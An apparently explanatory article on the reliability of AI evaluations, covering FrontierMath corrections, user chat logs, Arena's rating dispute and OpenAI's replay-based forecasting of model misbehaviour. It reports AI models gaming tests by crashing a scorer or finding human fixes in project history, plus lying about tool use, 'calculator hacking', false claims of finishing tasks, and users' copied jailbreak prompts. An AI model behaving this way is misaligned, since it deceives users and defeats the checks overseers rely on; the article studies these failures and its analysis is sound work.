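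In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4. The set had 43 problems by then, two of them public, so the score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated. 量子位 mentions Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as the previous leader with 90.2%, which is three fewer problems. A better model could solve at most one more private problem than Astra.

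Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4 and removed seven because of errors. After OpenAI noticed more mistakes than it expected, Epoch AI began a review in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 looked for suspicious problems and mathematicians checked them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported in May 2026 that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems.

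The rise from about 5% to 97.6% therefore combines better models with a better answer key. If all 19 errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 62% on the original 50 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, models have also had ten times as much text to work with on each problem since November 2025. But most of the improvement must be real, because the early scores were far below 62% and the leading score on the corrected version alone rose from 83.0% to 97.6% within about three months.

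### What the remedies can and cannot fix

**Private items** keep answers out of training data and off the web, as long as they stay private. Evaluators can then let models search the internet, as Epoch AI did in some FrontierMath tests. The main drawback is that few outsiders can check the items. Epoch AI first released FrontierMath in November 2024 and corrected errors in it 19 months later. Few people could have noticed those errors, because nearly all the problems were secret.

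It also matters who can see a private item. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of it. Under their agreement, Epoch AI could not disclose OpenAI's involvement without permission, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that the first announcement of the partnership didn't say who owned the data or who could see it. Of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, OpenAI had 28, with solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the 28. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the problems OpenAI could see and 50% of the others. For GPT-5.4 Pro, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 25% and 55% on Tier 4, but 52% and 42% on the easier tiers. Epoch AI found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences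 statistically significant. These results don't show that access helped, but they can't rule it out, because the sets are small and may differ in difficulty.

Morph lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 61.5% on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks and 51.5% on its private ones. Contamination would produce a gap in this direction, but the private code may also be harder. Keeping tasks private also doesn't protect the scorer. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench includes private tasks, and models still found ways to crash the server.

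**Regularly refreshed items** stay ahead of the training data and can postpone saturation. Epoch AI's latest benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, is the extreme case, because it consists of problems that no mathematician had solved when the company compiled the list in August 2026. Astra solved two of the 68. By late October, people and AI systems had solved 17, and Epoch AI noted that every solution was newer than the training data of any model it had tested. Contamination can't explain those successes. But this protection will expire as later models train on the published solutions, and a model with web access could look them up sooner.

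New items also make it harder to compare results over time. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with another test, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the overall index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Neither product had to change for this to happen. Evaluators can reduce this problem by retesting older models. When Epoch AI corrected the wording of one Tier 4 problem in January 2026, it gave the new version to every model that had scored over 10%.

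**Altered versions of old items** can expose memorisation. If someone changes the numbers in a published problem, a model that repeats the answer it remembers will get the new version wrong. A large drop in the score suggests contamination, but an alteration can also make a problem harder or introduce a mistake, and it won't expose a model that has memorised the method. Epoch AI ran such a test by accident when one of FrontierMath's public problems contained an error. Several models gave the right answer to the problem as printed, so they had evidently worked it out, at least in that case. Altering a problem also doesn't help if a model can look up the original and adapt its solution.

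Tasks that experts write specifically for evaluation avoid a weakness of SWE-bench, which uses tests that programmers wrote for other purposes. OpenAI now calls for experienced developers to write such benchmarks. It cites GDPval, a test of professional work in which specialists write private tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, but admits that this takes a lot of resources. Human grading also makes the test harder for outsiders to repeat exactly. Expertise alone isn't enough, though. Leading mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, and 42% of its problems still needed attention.

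**Sealed environments** are the direct remedy for retrieval. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that CAISI now runs coding tests entirely offline, and lets models in hacking tests install software and visit approved websites. This makes the tests somewhat less realistic, because programmers and security researchers do look things up. It also makes new scores less comparable with those from open environments. CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified, and discovered that other evaluators didn't only when it read their transcripts. Cutting the connection also doesn't help if the answer is already in the test environment. CAISI once left the solution to a Cybench puzzle in a configuration file, and on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, models found human fixes in the project's own history.

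These remedies don't repair defective items, which someone has to find first. AI reviewers have made the search easier, but the engineers who checked SWE-bench Pro found 49 more broken tasks than OpenAI's agents and researcher did. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes publishing every leaderboard with a record of its audits, its tests' hidden requirements and its checks for leaks, along with a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks. The second score would show buyers whether a model keeps its lead once the disputed tasks are removed.

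## Whose prompts are in data collected from users?

An evaluator who distrusts published test sets can use prompts that people have typed into a chatbot. This user data comes in three kinds. Logs of ordinary use record whole conversations with a chatbot, on any topic. Comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena collect prompts from visitors, who vote between two models' answers. Filtered sets are small selections from either source, often a few hundred prompts chosen for their difficulty or topic.

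A log can show how often something happens among a service's users, and votes show which answers the visitors preferred. A filtered set is a fixed test set of users' questions, and it no longer shows how common those questions were.

### Two public logs

The companies that run popular chatbots have the largest logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), two OpenAI researchers, explain in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that privacy usually prevents these companies from sharing their logs. Outside researchers often use two public collections of about a million conversations each.

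For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots online, one running OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other GPT-4. Visitors didn't need an account, but they had to accept a data agreement and then confirm in a pop-up window that the researchers could publish their conversations.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) contains conversations from a free website that offered 25 models and required no registration. Visitors could talk to one model, compare two models of their choice, or compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt. The dataset includes all three kinds of conversation, so some of its prompts came from people comparing models. Nearly half of the conversations were with one model, Vicuna-13B.

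| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2023 to May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Internet addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Consent | agreement and pop-up | terms of use |
| Personal information | removed from the text | conversations containing it removed where possible |
| Messages in English | 53% | 78% |

People seem to use chatbots differently in the two logs. When Zhao and colleagues sorted a sample of English conversations by their opening request, 61.9% asked for assistance or creative writing and only 6.7% for code. Zheng and colleagues grouped prompts from 100,000 English conversations into 20 topics and found that most concerned coding and software. The different methods may explain part of the gap, but *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for browsing both logs, also found distinct interests, such as writing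 instructions for the image generator Midjourney in WildChat and chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

A failure rate for "real users" depends on the mix of requests in the log. If a model fails on 10% of coding requests and 2% of everything else, it fails 2.5% of the time with WildChat's share of coding and 6% of the time in a log where half the requests are about code.

### From a person's question to a line in the data

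Both research teams warn that their visitors were unusual. Zhao and colleagues ran their chatbots on Hugging Face, where they expected many visitors to work in computing, and links on the discussion site Reddit brought in more people from particular communities. Zheng and colleagues believe that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) calls the LMSYS conversations "evaluation sessions". Claims about "real users" based on either log therefore describe people who found a free research chatbot and wanted to use it.

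Visitors also choose between models on the same site, which can make the models look more different than they are. Zheng and colleagues used an automatic moderation tool to flag unsafe messages. It flagged replies in 21.6% of conversations with Vicuna-33B and 2.7% of those with the smaller Vicuna-13B. But it also flagged users' messages in 22.8% and 3.2% of those conversations, respectively. When a user's messages were flagged, Vicuna-33B's replies were flagged 95% of the time and Vicuna-13B's 85% of the time. Most of the eightfold gap therefore came from what people asked, and scoring every conversation with the same tool doesn't remove that difference.

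WildChat also has no prompts from people who refused its terms, because they couldn't use the chatbot. People with a confidential contract or an embarrassing symptom had good reason to go elsewhere. But Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted others who wanted to write things they would avoid on a site with accounts. At least one of two automatic detectors flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic. Among the messages flagged by one of them, OpenAI's moderation tool, 88.5% were classed as sexual. WildChat may therefore underrepresent some kinds of sensitive conversation and overrepresent others.

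A larger log doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a tenth of all conversations never reach a public log because their users wouldn't agree to share them, and the model fails in 1% of the rest. The overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%, depending on how often the model fails in the missing tenth. Collecting ten million conversations instead of one million wouldn't narrow that range.

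Privacy filters then change what remains. The software that Zhao and colleagues used removed names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and links, but kept the conversations. This preserves the mix of topics but alters some prompts, so a request to check the address on a letter may stop making sense. Zheng and colleagues instead tried to remove whole conversations that contained personal information, which probably leaves too few letters, CVs and other tasks in which people give their names. If a model fails on the remaining prompts, the failure is still real, but its measured frequency may be wrong.

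Finally, evaluators choose what to keep. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) started with all 1,039,785 WildChat conversations and kept the 478,498 in English. It then dropped conversations that ended in an immediate refusal or that WildChat's labels marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and randomly sampled 100,000 of the rest. These choices are sensible for a study of failures that users may not notice, but they mean that the results describe fairly cooperative English conversations, which make up less than half of the log. They also exclude any harmless request that the model wrongly refused at the outset, although the paper attributes most of the immediate refusals to invalid input.

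A few heavy users can also dominate a count of conversations, so the share of conversations that contain a certain prompt is a poor guide to the share of people who send it. Zhao and colleagues found one ready-made prompt for obtaining sexual stories 3,903 times, but it came from only 211 users, whom they identified by IP address.

Even a complete transcript doesn't record what the user was trying to achieve. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot in which 26 students submitted ChatGPT conversations along with their purpose, a comment on the outcome and a satisfaction rating. The average rating was 4.19 out of 5, yet 23.1% of the conversations didn't meet the student's goal. Conversations with several exchanges failed 2.5 times as often as those with one, so a long transcript that an analyst would take as a sign of interest may be a sign of trouble. The participants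 chose which conversations to submit, and the researchers asked them to leave out private ones, so the 23.1% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT fails students.

### How the mix has changed

Even a log that was representative in 2023 would now be out of date. Sheahan and Carroll examined about 100,000 conversations from WildChat and found that roughly 67% had no more than two user messages. In 3%, the user sent only a greeting. People now also give models long tasks that involve tools and many steps, which WildChat hardly covers. When they replayed the conversations with recent models, Sheahan and Carroll found that the results matched actual use least well for these tasks.

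The best measured change in users' prompts comes from Chatbot Arena, which began as part of the LMSYS project and is now called Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. The proportion of mathematics, coding and longer conversations also grew. These figures describe the site's visitors, who may have changed for reasons that have little to do with chatbot use in general. For example, the share of Chinese prompts peaked at 16.4% in March 2024, when the site introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and had fallen to 6.2% by January 2025.

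Newer data from users can be less reliable. An extended version of WildChat runs until July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in its daily traffic. The paper removed 3,099 internet addresses that accounted for 677,000 conversations, more than 200 each. It also left out everything from September 2024 onwards, because much of the later activity didn't look like conversation.

### How Arena turns votes into scores

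Arena's visitors vote without knowing which two models they are comparing, and they can also declare a tie. Simply counting wins would be unfair, since a model that mostly meets weak opponents would win more often. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sport. It gives each model *i* a positive strength *πᵢ* and assumes that the probability of *i* beating *j* is

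P(*i* beats *j*) = *πᵢ*/(*πᵢ* + *πⱼ*)

A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to scores. Arena uses a scale from chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If Model A has 1,300 points and Model B has 1,200, A's strength is 10^(100/400), or about 1.78, times B's. Ignoring ties, A should win 1.78/(1.78 + 1), or about 64%, of the votes between them and lose the other 36%.

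The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly if comparisons with other models connect them. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, it predicts that A would usually beat C. But if A is better at one kind of prompt and B at another, which of them wins more often again depends partly on the mix of prompts, and Arena's visitors set that mix.

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts, and a model's score estimates how often they would prefer its answers. It is uncertain whether they would also prefer those answers at work. The site rejects prompts of more than 12,000 characters, which excludes most long documents. Singh and colleagues also cite an analysis of 33,000 Arena conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

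Visitors also repeat their own prompts and one another's. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-message conversations and found that removing duplicates and close matches cut the number by about 20% on average. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January 2025. A company with one month's prompts therefore knows some of the prompts likely to be used in the next month's test.

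### The dispute over private testing

Singh and colleagues used records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had its own models on the site. To find models that companies were testing in secret, they also collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 in which they asked the models to identify themselves. They found 27 unreleased variants from Meta, which was preparing to launch Llama 4, and 10 from Google. A company could test many variants, release the one with the best score and never publish the others' results.

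Choosing the best score creates a bias even if all the variants are equally good, because each score contains some luck and the highest probably belongs to a variant that was lucky. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same Cohere model twice. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated choosing among many variants, but they report the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

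Arena replied that the simulation does not show what happens on its site, because the researchers had chosen how much the variants' scores would differ. It estimated that the best of 50 variants would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. It added that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any company could submit several variants if there was capacity.

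The two sides are partly describing different effects. The identical copies had margins of error of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With 27 such copies, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average. That is enough to move a model up several places, but it raises the model's predicted chance of beating an equally good one only from 50% to 53%. Arena's estimate of 11 points is plausible for a test with more votes. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require variants that differ in how much visitors like them. The winner's score would then reflect visitors' actual preferences, but the company would have chosen the model for pleasing Arena's visitors.

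Meta's launch of Llama 4 shows why that matters. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes a statement from Arena's operators that Meta had entered a version "customized" for human preference and should have made this clearer. The operators then added the publicly available version to the site. In their first response to Singh and colleagues, they stressed that Arena publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison objected in a separate comment that they had ignored the main point, which was that companies could try dozens of models and keep quiet about the weaker ones. Publishing only the released model's score does nothing to prevent this selection.

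The dispute over access to Arena's data is partly about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%. Fully open-source models received 8.9%, and models like Llama, whose makers publish the finished model but not everything needed to build it, received 29.7%. Arena objected to a claim that open-source models received only 8.8%, saying that open models made up 40.9%. That is close to the paper's combined total of 38.6% for the two groups. Arena also acknowledges showing the best models more often, which it says improves the site for visitors.

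To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model and tested them on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with a language model as the judge. The version with no Arena data in its training mix beat a rival model 23.5% of the time, and the version with 70% Arena data won 49.9% of the time. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell slightly. Arena pointed out that no human voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show that the model would rise as much on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues note that Arena-Hard rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's, but a close match among existing models doesn't guarantee that a model trained on Arena prompts would gain equally on both. The experiment is better evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts than of how much it helps.

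A retired model keeps a score based on the prompts users sent while it was active. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. They also ran a simulation with four models, in which they shifted the mix of tasks and withdrew one model halfway through. This changed the ranking even among the models that remained.

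Arena has since changed some of its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says that the score of a model it tested anonymously is "preliminary" until the model gets enough new votes after release. Arena had originally promised this only when a company tested more than 10 variants at once. Under a policy updated on 30 April 2026, Arena also requires companies to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If a model isn't publicly available within two weeks of its score, Arena takes it off the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

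New votes reduce the advantage of luck, and the written confirmation addresses what happened with Llama 4. But companies may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before release, so a high Arena score can still belong to the best of an unknown number of attempts. Singh and colleagues had called for Arena to publish every score permanently.

Some of Arena's newer scores don't come from votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, one measure of AI agents' performance now uses a language model to decide whether a command failed and whether the agent was at fault. Readers need to know which leaderboard a score comes from before they treat it as a measure of human preference.

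### What filtering adds and removes

Many user prompts are useless for comparing models, because nearly every model answers them equally well. To find better ones, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo rate Arena prompts from 1 to 10 for how well they would test problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. In visitors' votes, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on 52% of 50 high-rated prompts but only 22% of 50 low-rated ones. The researchers then assembled Arena-Hard-200 from the prompts that three models all rated at least 9. It separated commercial models from open ones more clearly than an older benchmark did.

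WildBench applies the same idea to WildChat. Zhao and colleagues withheld 14,743 conversations from the public log for WildBench, which also made the questions less likely to end up in training data. Singh and colleagues described the 500-prompt Arena-Hard as widely used in 2025. Sheahan and Carroll still mentioned WildBench in 2026, as one of several benchmarks that select small sets of difficult WildChat prompts. For their own work, they took a random sample of WildChat to estimate how often failures occur.

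A filtered set can't provide such an estimate. Zheng and colleagues also collected 50 attempts to make models produce forbidden content, taking the five most effective against each of ten models. GPT-4 gave flagged replies to 34% of them. In the full log, GPT-4 gave flagged replies after a flagged user message in 109 of 7,304 conversations, or 1.5%. The 34% is useful for comparing GPT-4 with Llama-2-13B-chat, which gave flagged replies to 16% of the same attempts, but it is more than 20 times too high as an estimate of the rate for the site's users.

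Filtering for difficulty also removes easy prompts that matter because they are common. A model that responded badly to a simple greeting would fail in at least 3% of the WildChat conversations that Sheahan and Carroll examined, but a benchmark of difficult problems would probably not include a greeting. The filter also selects prompts that were hard for models at the time, so sets from 2023 and 2024 can saturate like any other benchmark.

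### How far attack benchmarks are from ordinary prompts

AdvBench and HarmBench, with 520 and 400 prompts, are two of the best-known fixed tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests. Kaur compared the narrow range of prompts in these safety benchmarks with ordinary use, represented by 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Prompts within a benchmark had an average similarity of 0.18, measured by how many distinctive words they shared, compared with 0.057 between benchmark prompts and user queries. When a neural network compared the prompts' meanings, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055.

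Some of this gap is expected, because requests for help with crimes share a subject, whereas ordinary queries range from code to poetry. But Kaur also found that the two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as they differed from the user queries, so agreement between the benchmarks would not show that either represents actual use.

The comparison doesn't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attackers' prompts. Kaur notes that a test can differ greatly from ordinary use and still be close to actual attacks, as its designers intend, and knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question. The public logs do contain some real attacks: Zhao and colleagues found that many WildChat users had copied prompts from the internet for getting around a model's restrictions, and the most common one was used to produce sexual stories. The logs probably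 contain few prompts from people planning serious crimes, who would have little reason to reveal their plans to a chatbot that asks for permission to publish the conversation.

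## Can replaying users' conversations predict how a new model will behave?

Before a release, a developer needs to estimate how the new model will behave with existing users, but logs of past conversations only record how older models behaved. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for making this estimate, called deployment simulation, which replays the opening part of past conversations and has the unreleased model write the next response. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested it with data from four releases in the GPT-5 series, using only the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. Three of the researchers had written about the approach in a December 2025 blog post, and the paper uses a refined version of that post's list of misaligned behaviours.

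### From an old conversation to a forecast

The method has six steps.

1. *Sample openings.* The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. *Regenerate the response.* The unreleased model writes the next response, in conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
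3. *Look for new failures.* An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on the researchers' list.
4. *Freeze the scorers.* The researchers add any new kinds to the list and fix a grading prompt for each behaviour, so that nobody can adjust the definition later.
5. *Forecast.* The share of responses that a scorer flags becomes the forecast for that behaviour.
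6. *Check.* After release, the same scorers grade real responses from the new model.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 about train fares and then wrote, "And how much would that be for four people?" The replay keeps the conversation up to and including that question, then replaces GPT-5.2's next answer with one from GPT-5.4. A scorer might then check whether GPT-5.4 claimed to have looked something up when it had only multiplied the fare by four.

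A replay estimates the overall failure rate with the earlier formula, taking the weights *wᵢ* from the old model's users and measuring the failure rates *fᵢ* on the new model. The forecast can be wrong if users start asking for different things, or if the new model behaves differently in the replay than in the product.

The researchers sample messages, so they estimate a rate per response, and heavy users again count for more. The replay also ends after one response, so it can't show how users would react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns, but this did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

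### The test on GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All of them came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out:

- temporary chats
- conversations by OpenAI's own employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for companies
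- the API, through which other companies' software uses the models
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- conversations with attached files

The forecasts therefore cover ordinary text chats. They give little evidence of how the model will behave when a law firm uploads contracts or a programmer lets an agent edit code.

The researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven concerned content that OpenAI's rules forbid or restrict, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were classed as misalignment, such as inventing a tool's result or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking did all the grading.

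The timing of the forecasts matters because researchers who already know the outcome can adjust a method until it fits. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, which they say was before the model's release. After the release they made the replay more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. The main results come from these new forecasts, made when the model was already in use, but the team reports that none of them looked at the outcomes until 21 April. OpenAI's announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered without mentioning this update.

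The comparison used two simpler forecasts. One was that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 had. The other was based on Challenging Prompts, a test set of real users' prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The set covers nine of the 20 behaviours, and OpenAI reports results on it with its new models.

### Where the forecasts were right and wrong

The results for GPT-5.4 were mixed, as a selection of six behaviours shows. The rates are per 100,000 responses.

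| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's most impressive success was forecasting that the rate of lying about tools would triple, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's record.

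The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was for a sharp fall, but the behaviour became three times as common, so the observed rate was 21 times the predicted one. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

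The researchers also tested how well replays predict whether a behaviour's rate will rise or fall. They pooled three releases and used the nine behaviours that Challenging Prompts covers. In 13 cases the observed rate had changed by at least 1.5×. Replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and Challenging Prompts did in 7.

Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4. The other nine come from analyses of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 that the researchers ran after those models' release. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts occurred because no model failed on any of its prompts about extremism, so the test set could only predict a tie, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better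 than chance.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 combinations of behaviour and release. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model, and any forecast that reflects which ones are common will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is roughly 1.5× for both.

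### The two baselines

For the formal comparison, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If a forecast gives a behaviour the probability *p*, and the scorer flags *K* of *N* real responses, the score is

−(*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*))/*N*

A lower score is better. The researchers averaged the difference between the replay's score and the baseline's over all behaviours. To find how often a result at least as favourable to the replay would arise by chance, they went through every combination in which each behaviour's two forecasts were either swapped or left as they were. With nine behaviours, there are 512 combinations.

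| Version of the forecasts | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, first registration | better on 11 of 20, *p* = 0.64 | better on 7 of 9, *p* = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after the update | better on 12 of 20, *p* = 0.20 | better on 8 of 9, *p* = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | better on 11 of 20, *p* = 0.66 | better on 6 of 9, *p* = 0.047 |

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers corrected two errors. They had made a mistake in their calculations for the Challenging Prompts baseline, and fixing it made that baseline stronger. They had also copied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change baseline look worse than it was. Both corrections weakened the case for their own method, which is evidence of their honesty. But they describe the final *p* = 0.047 as not confirmatory, because they changed the analysis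 after seeing the data. The forecasts of 6 March did not significantly beat either baseline.

A *p* of 0.66 doesn't support the claim that the replay beats an assumption of no change, but it doesn't show that the two are equally good either. The scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours, and a few of them determine the result. The replay lost more on fabricated facts alone than it did across all 20 behaviours combined, and it gained nearly as much on lying about tools.

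Williams and colleagues point out that the replay did better on large changes, which are the ones a developer mainly wants warning of. It had a smaller error than the old rates for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but for only three of the other nine. This comparison favours the replay, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by at least 1.5× on any behaviour whose rate changed by that much. A developer also can't tell before release which behaviours those will be. If a replay predicts a large rise, the developer has to decide whether to believe it, and the result on all 20 behaviours is the relevant one for that decision.

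The case against using Challenging Prompts to predict how often a model will produce disallowed content is stronger. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content on 6.7% of those prompts and in 0.11% of ordinary responses, a ratio of about 60. For graphic violence the ratio was about 1,200, so no single conversion factor can turn these scores into rates for ordinary use.

The researchers therefore fitted a separate line for each behaviour, using only three earlier models, to relate the logarithm of the test score to the logarithm of the rate in use. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the prompts about non-violent crime, so the line for that behaviour predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The replay predicted 12.0, and the observed rate was 11.4.

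Another problem is that the prompts were selected because older models failed on them. A new model may have learned to handle these prompts but fail on others that older models handled well.

### Looking for failures that nobody has listed

Forecasts cover only behaviours for which someone has written a scorer. The audit in the third step is meant to find the rest. During the study period, OpenAI knew of one significant new form of misalignment in ChatGPT, the calculator hacking that appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran the audit on a simulated deployment of that model and concluded that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release.

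The researchers call this one success, with a fairly common behaviour, limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. They found no new type of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations and concluded that none occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 responses. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects every type that appears at least ten times in the sample. In the GPT-5.4 forecast, replaying conversations also made a known behaviour appear 21 times rarer than it was, so a replay can hide a new behaviour that depends on tools in the same way.

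OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and recommends red teaming and other targeted tests for very rare failures.

### Where the errors came from

When a forecast is wrong, either users' requests have changed or the replay differs from the real product. To tell these causes apart, Williams and colleagues ran a second replay after GPT-5.4's release, in which the model answered openings from its own real conversations.

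In an invented example, GPT-5.4 shows a behaviour 20 times per 100,000 responses in real use. When it replays its own conversations, the rate is 10. The openings are from the right period, so this 2× error must come from the replay environment. When it replays GPT-5.2's conversations, the rate is 15. The model and environment are the same in both replays, so the 1.5× difference between them comes from the openings. The second replay is the actual forecast, and its error is only 1.33× (15 against 20) because the two errors partly cancel out.

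In the real data, the environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one on calculator hacking. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. They suspect the main cause was that their replays generated responses through different software from the live product, which they say they have since corrected. If they are right, this is encouraging for the method, because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will want.

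But the comparison covers the step from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, two chatbots that people used in much the same way. If a new model could suddenly do a week's work unsupervised, people would give it tasks that don't appear in the old logs. The researchers caution that their results are no evidence that the method would still work after such a jump.

Requests and behaviour also shift while one model is in use. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week within a deployment than it did between models, though the behaviours that varied most changed more between models. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's adjustments, such as new standing instructions to the model. The researchers had sampled openings from a long period to cover seasonal differences, but now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

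### Replaying work with tools

Conversations are hardest to replay when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. Each result depends on the state of the files and systems at that moment. If the new model opens a file that the old model never touched, the log won't contain the file's contents. Rebuilding every outside system as it was that day is often impossible. Connecting the unreleased model to the live systems would be dangerous, because it could delete data or leak secrets before the test has shown whether it does such things.

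Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools. The unreleased model issues a command, and the simulator writes what the command would have returned. To make its answers realistic, the researchers gave the simulator four aids:

- the original conversation, so that it can return the same result to the same command and reproduce failures such as a lost connection
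- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed environment where it can run commands that don't need the network
- a searchable collection of tool calls and results from other conversations
- read-only access to network services

They tried this on roughly 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 redid the last stage of each task with simulated tools. Another copy of GPT-5.4 then saw the real and simulated versions in random order and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulation for the real version 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

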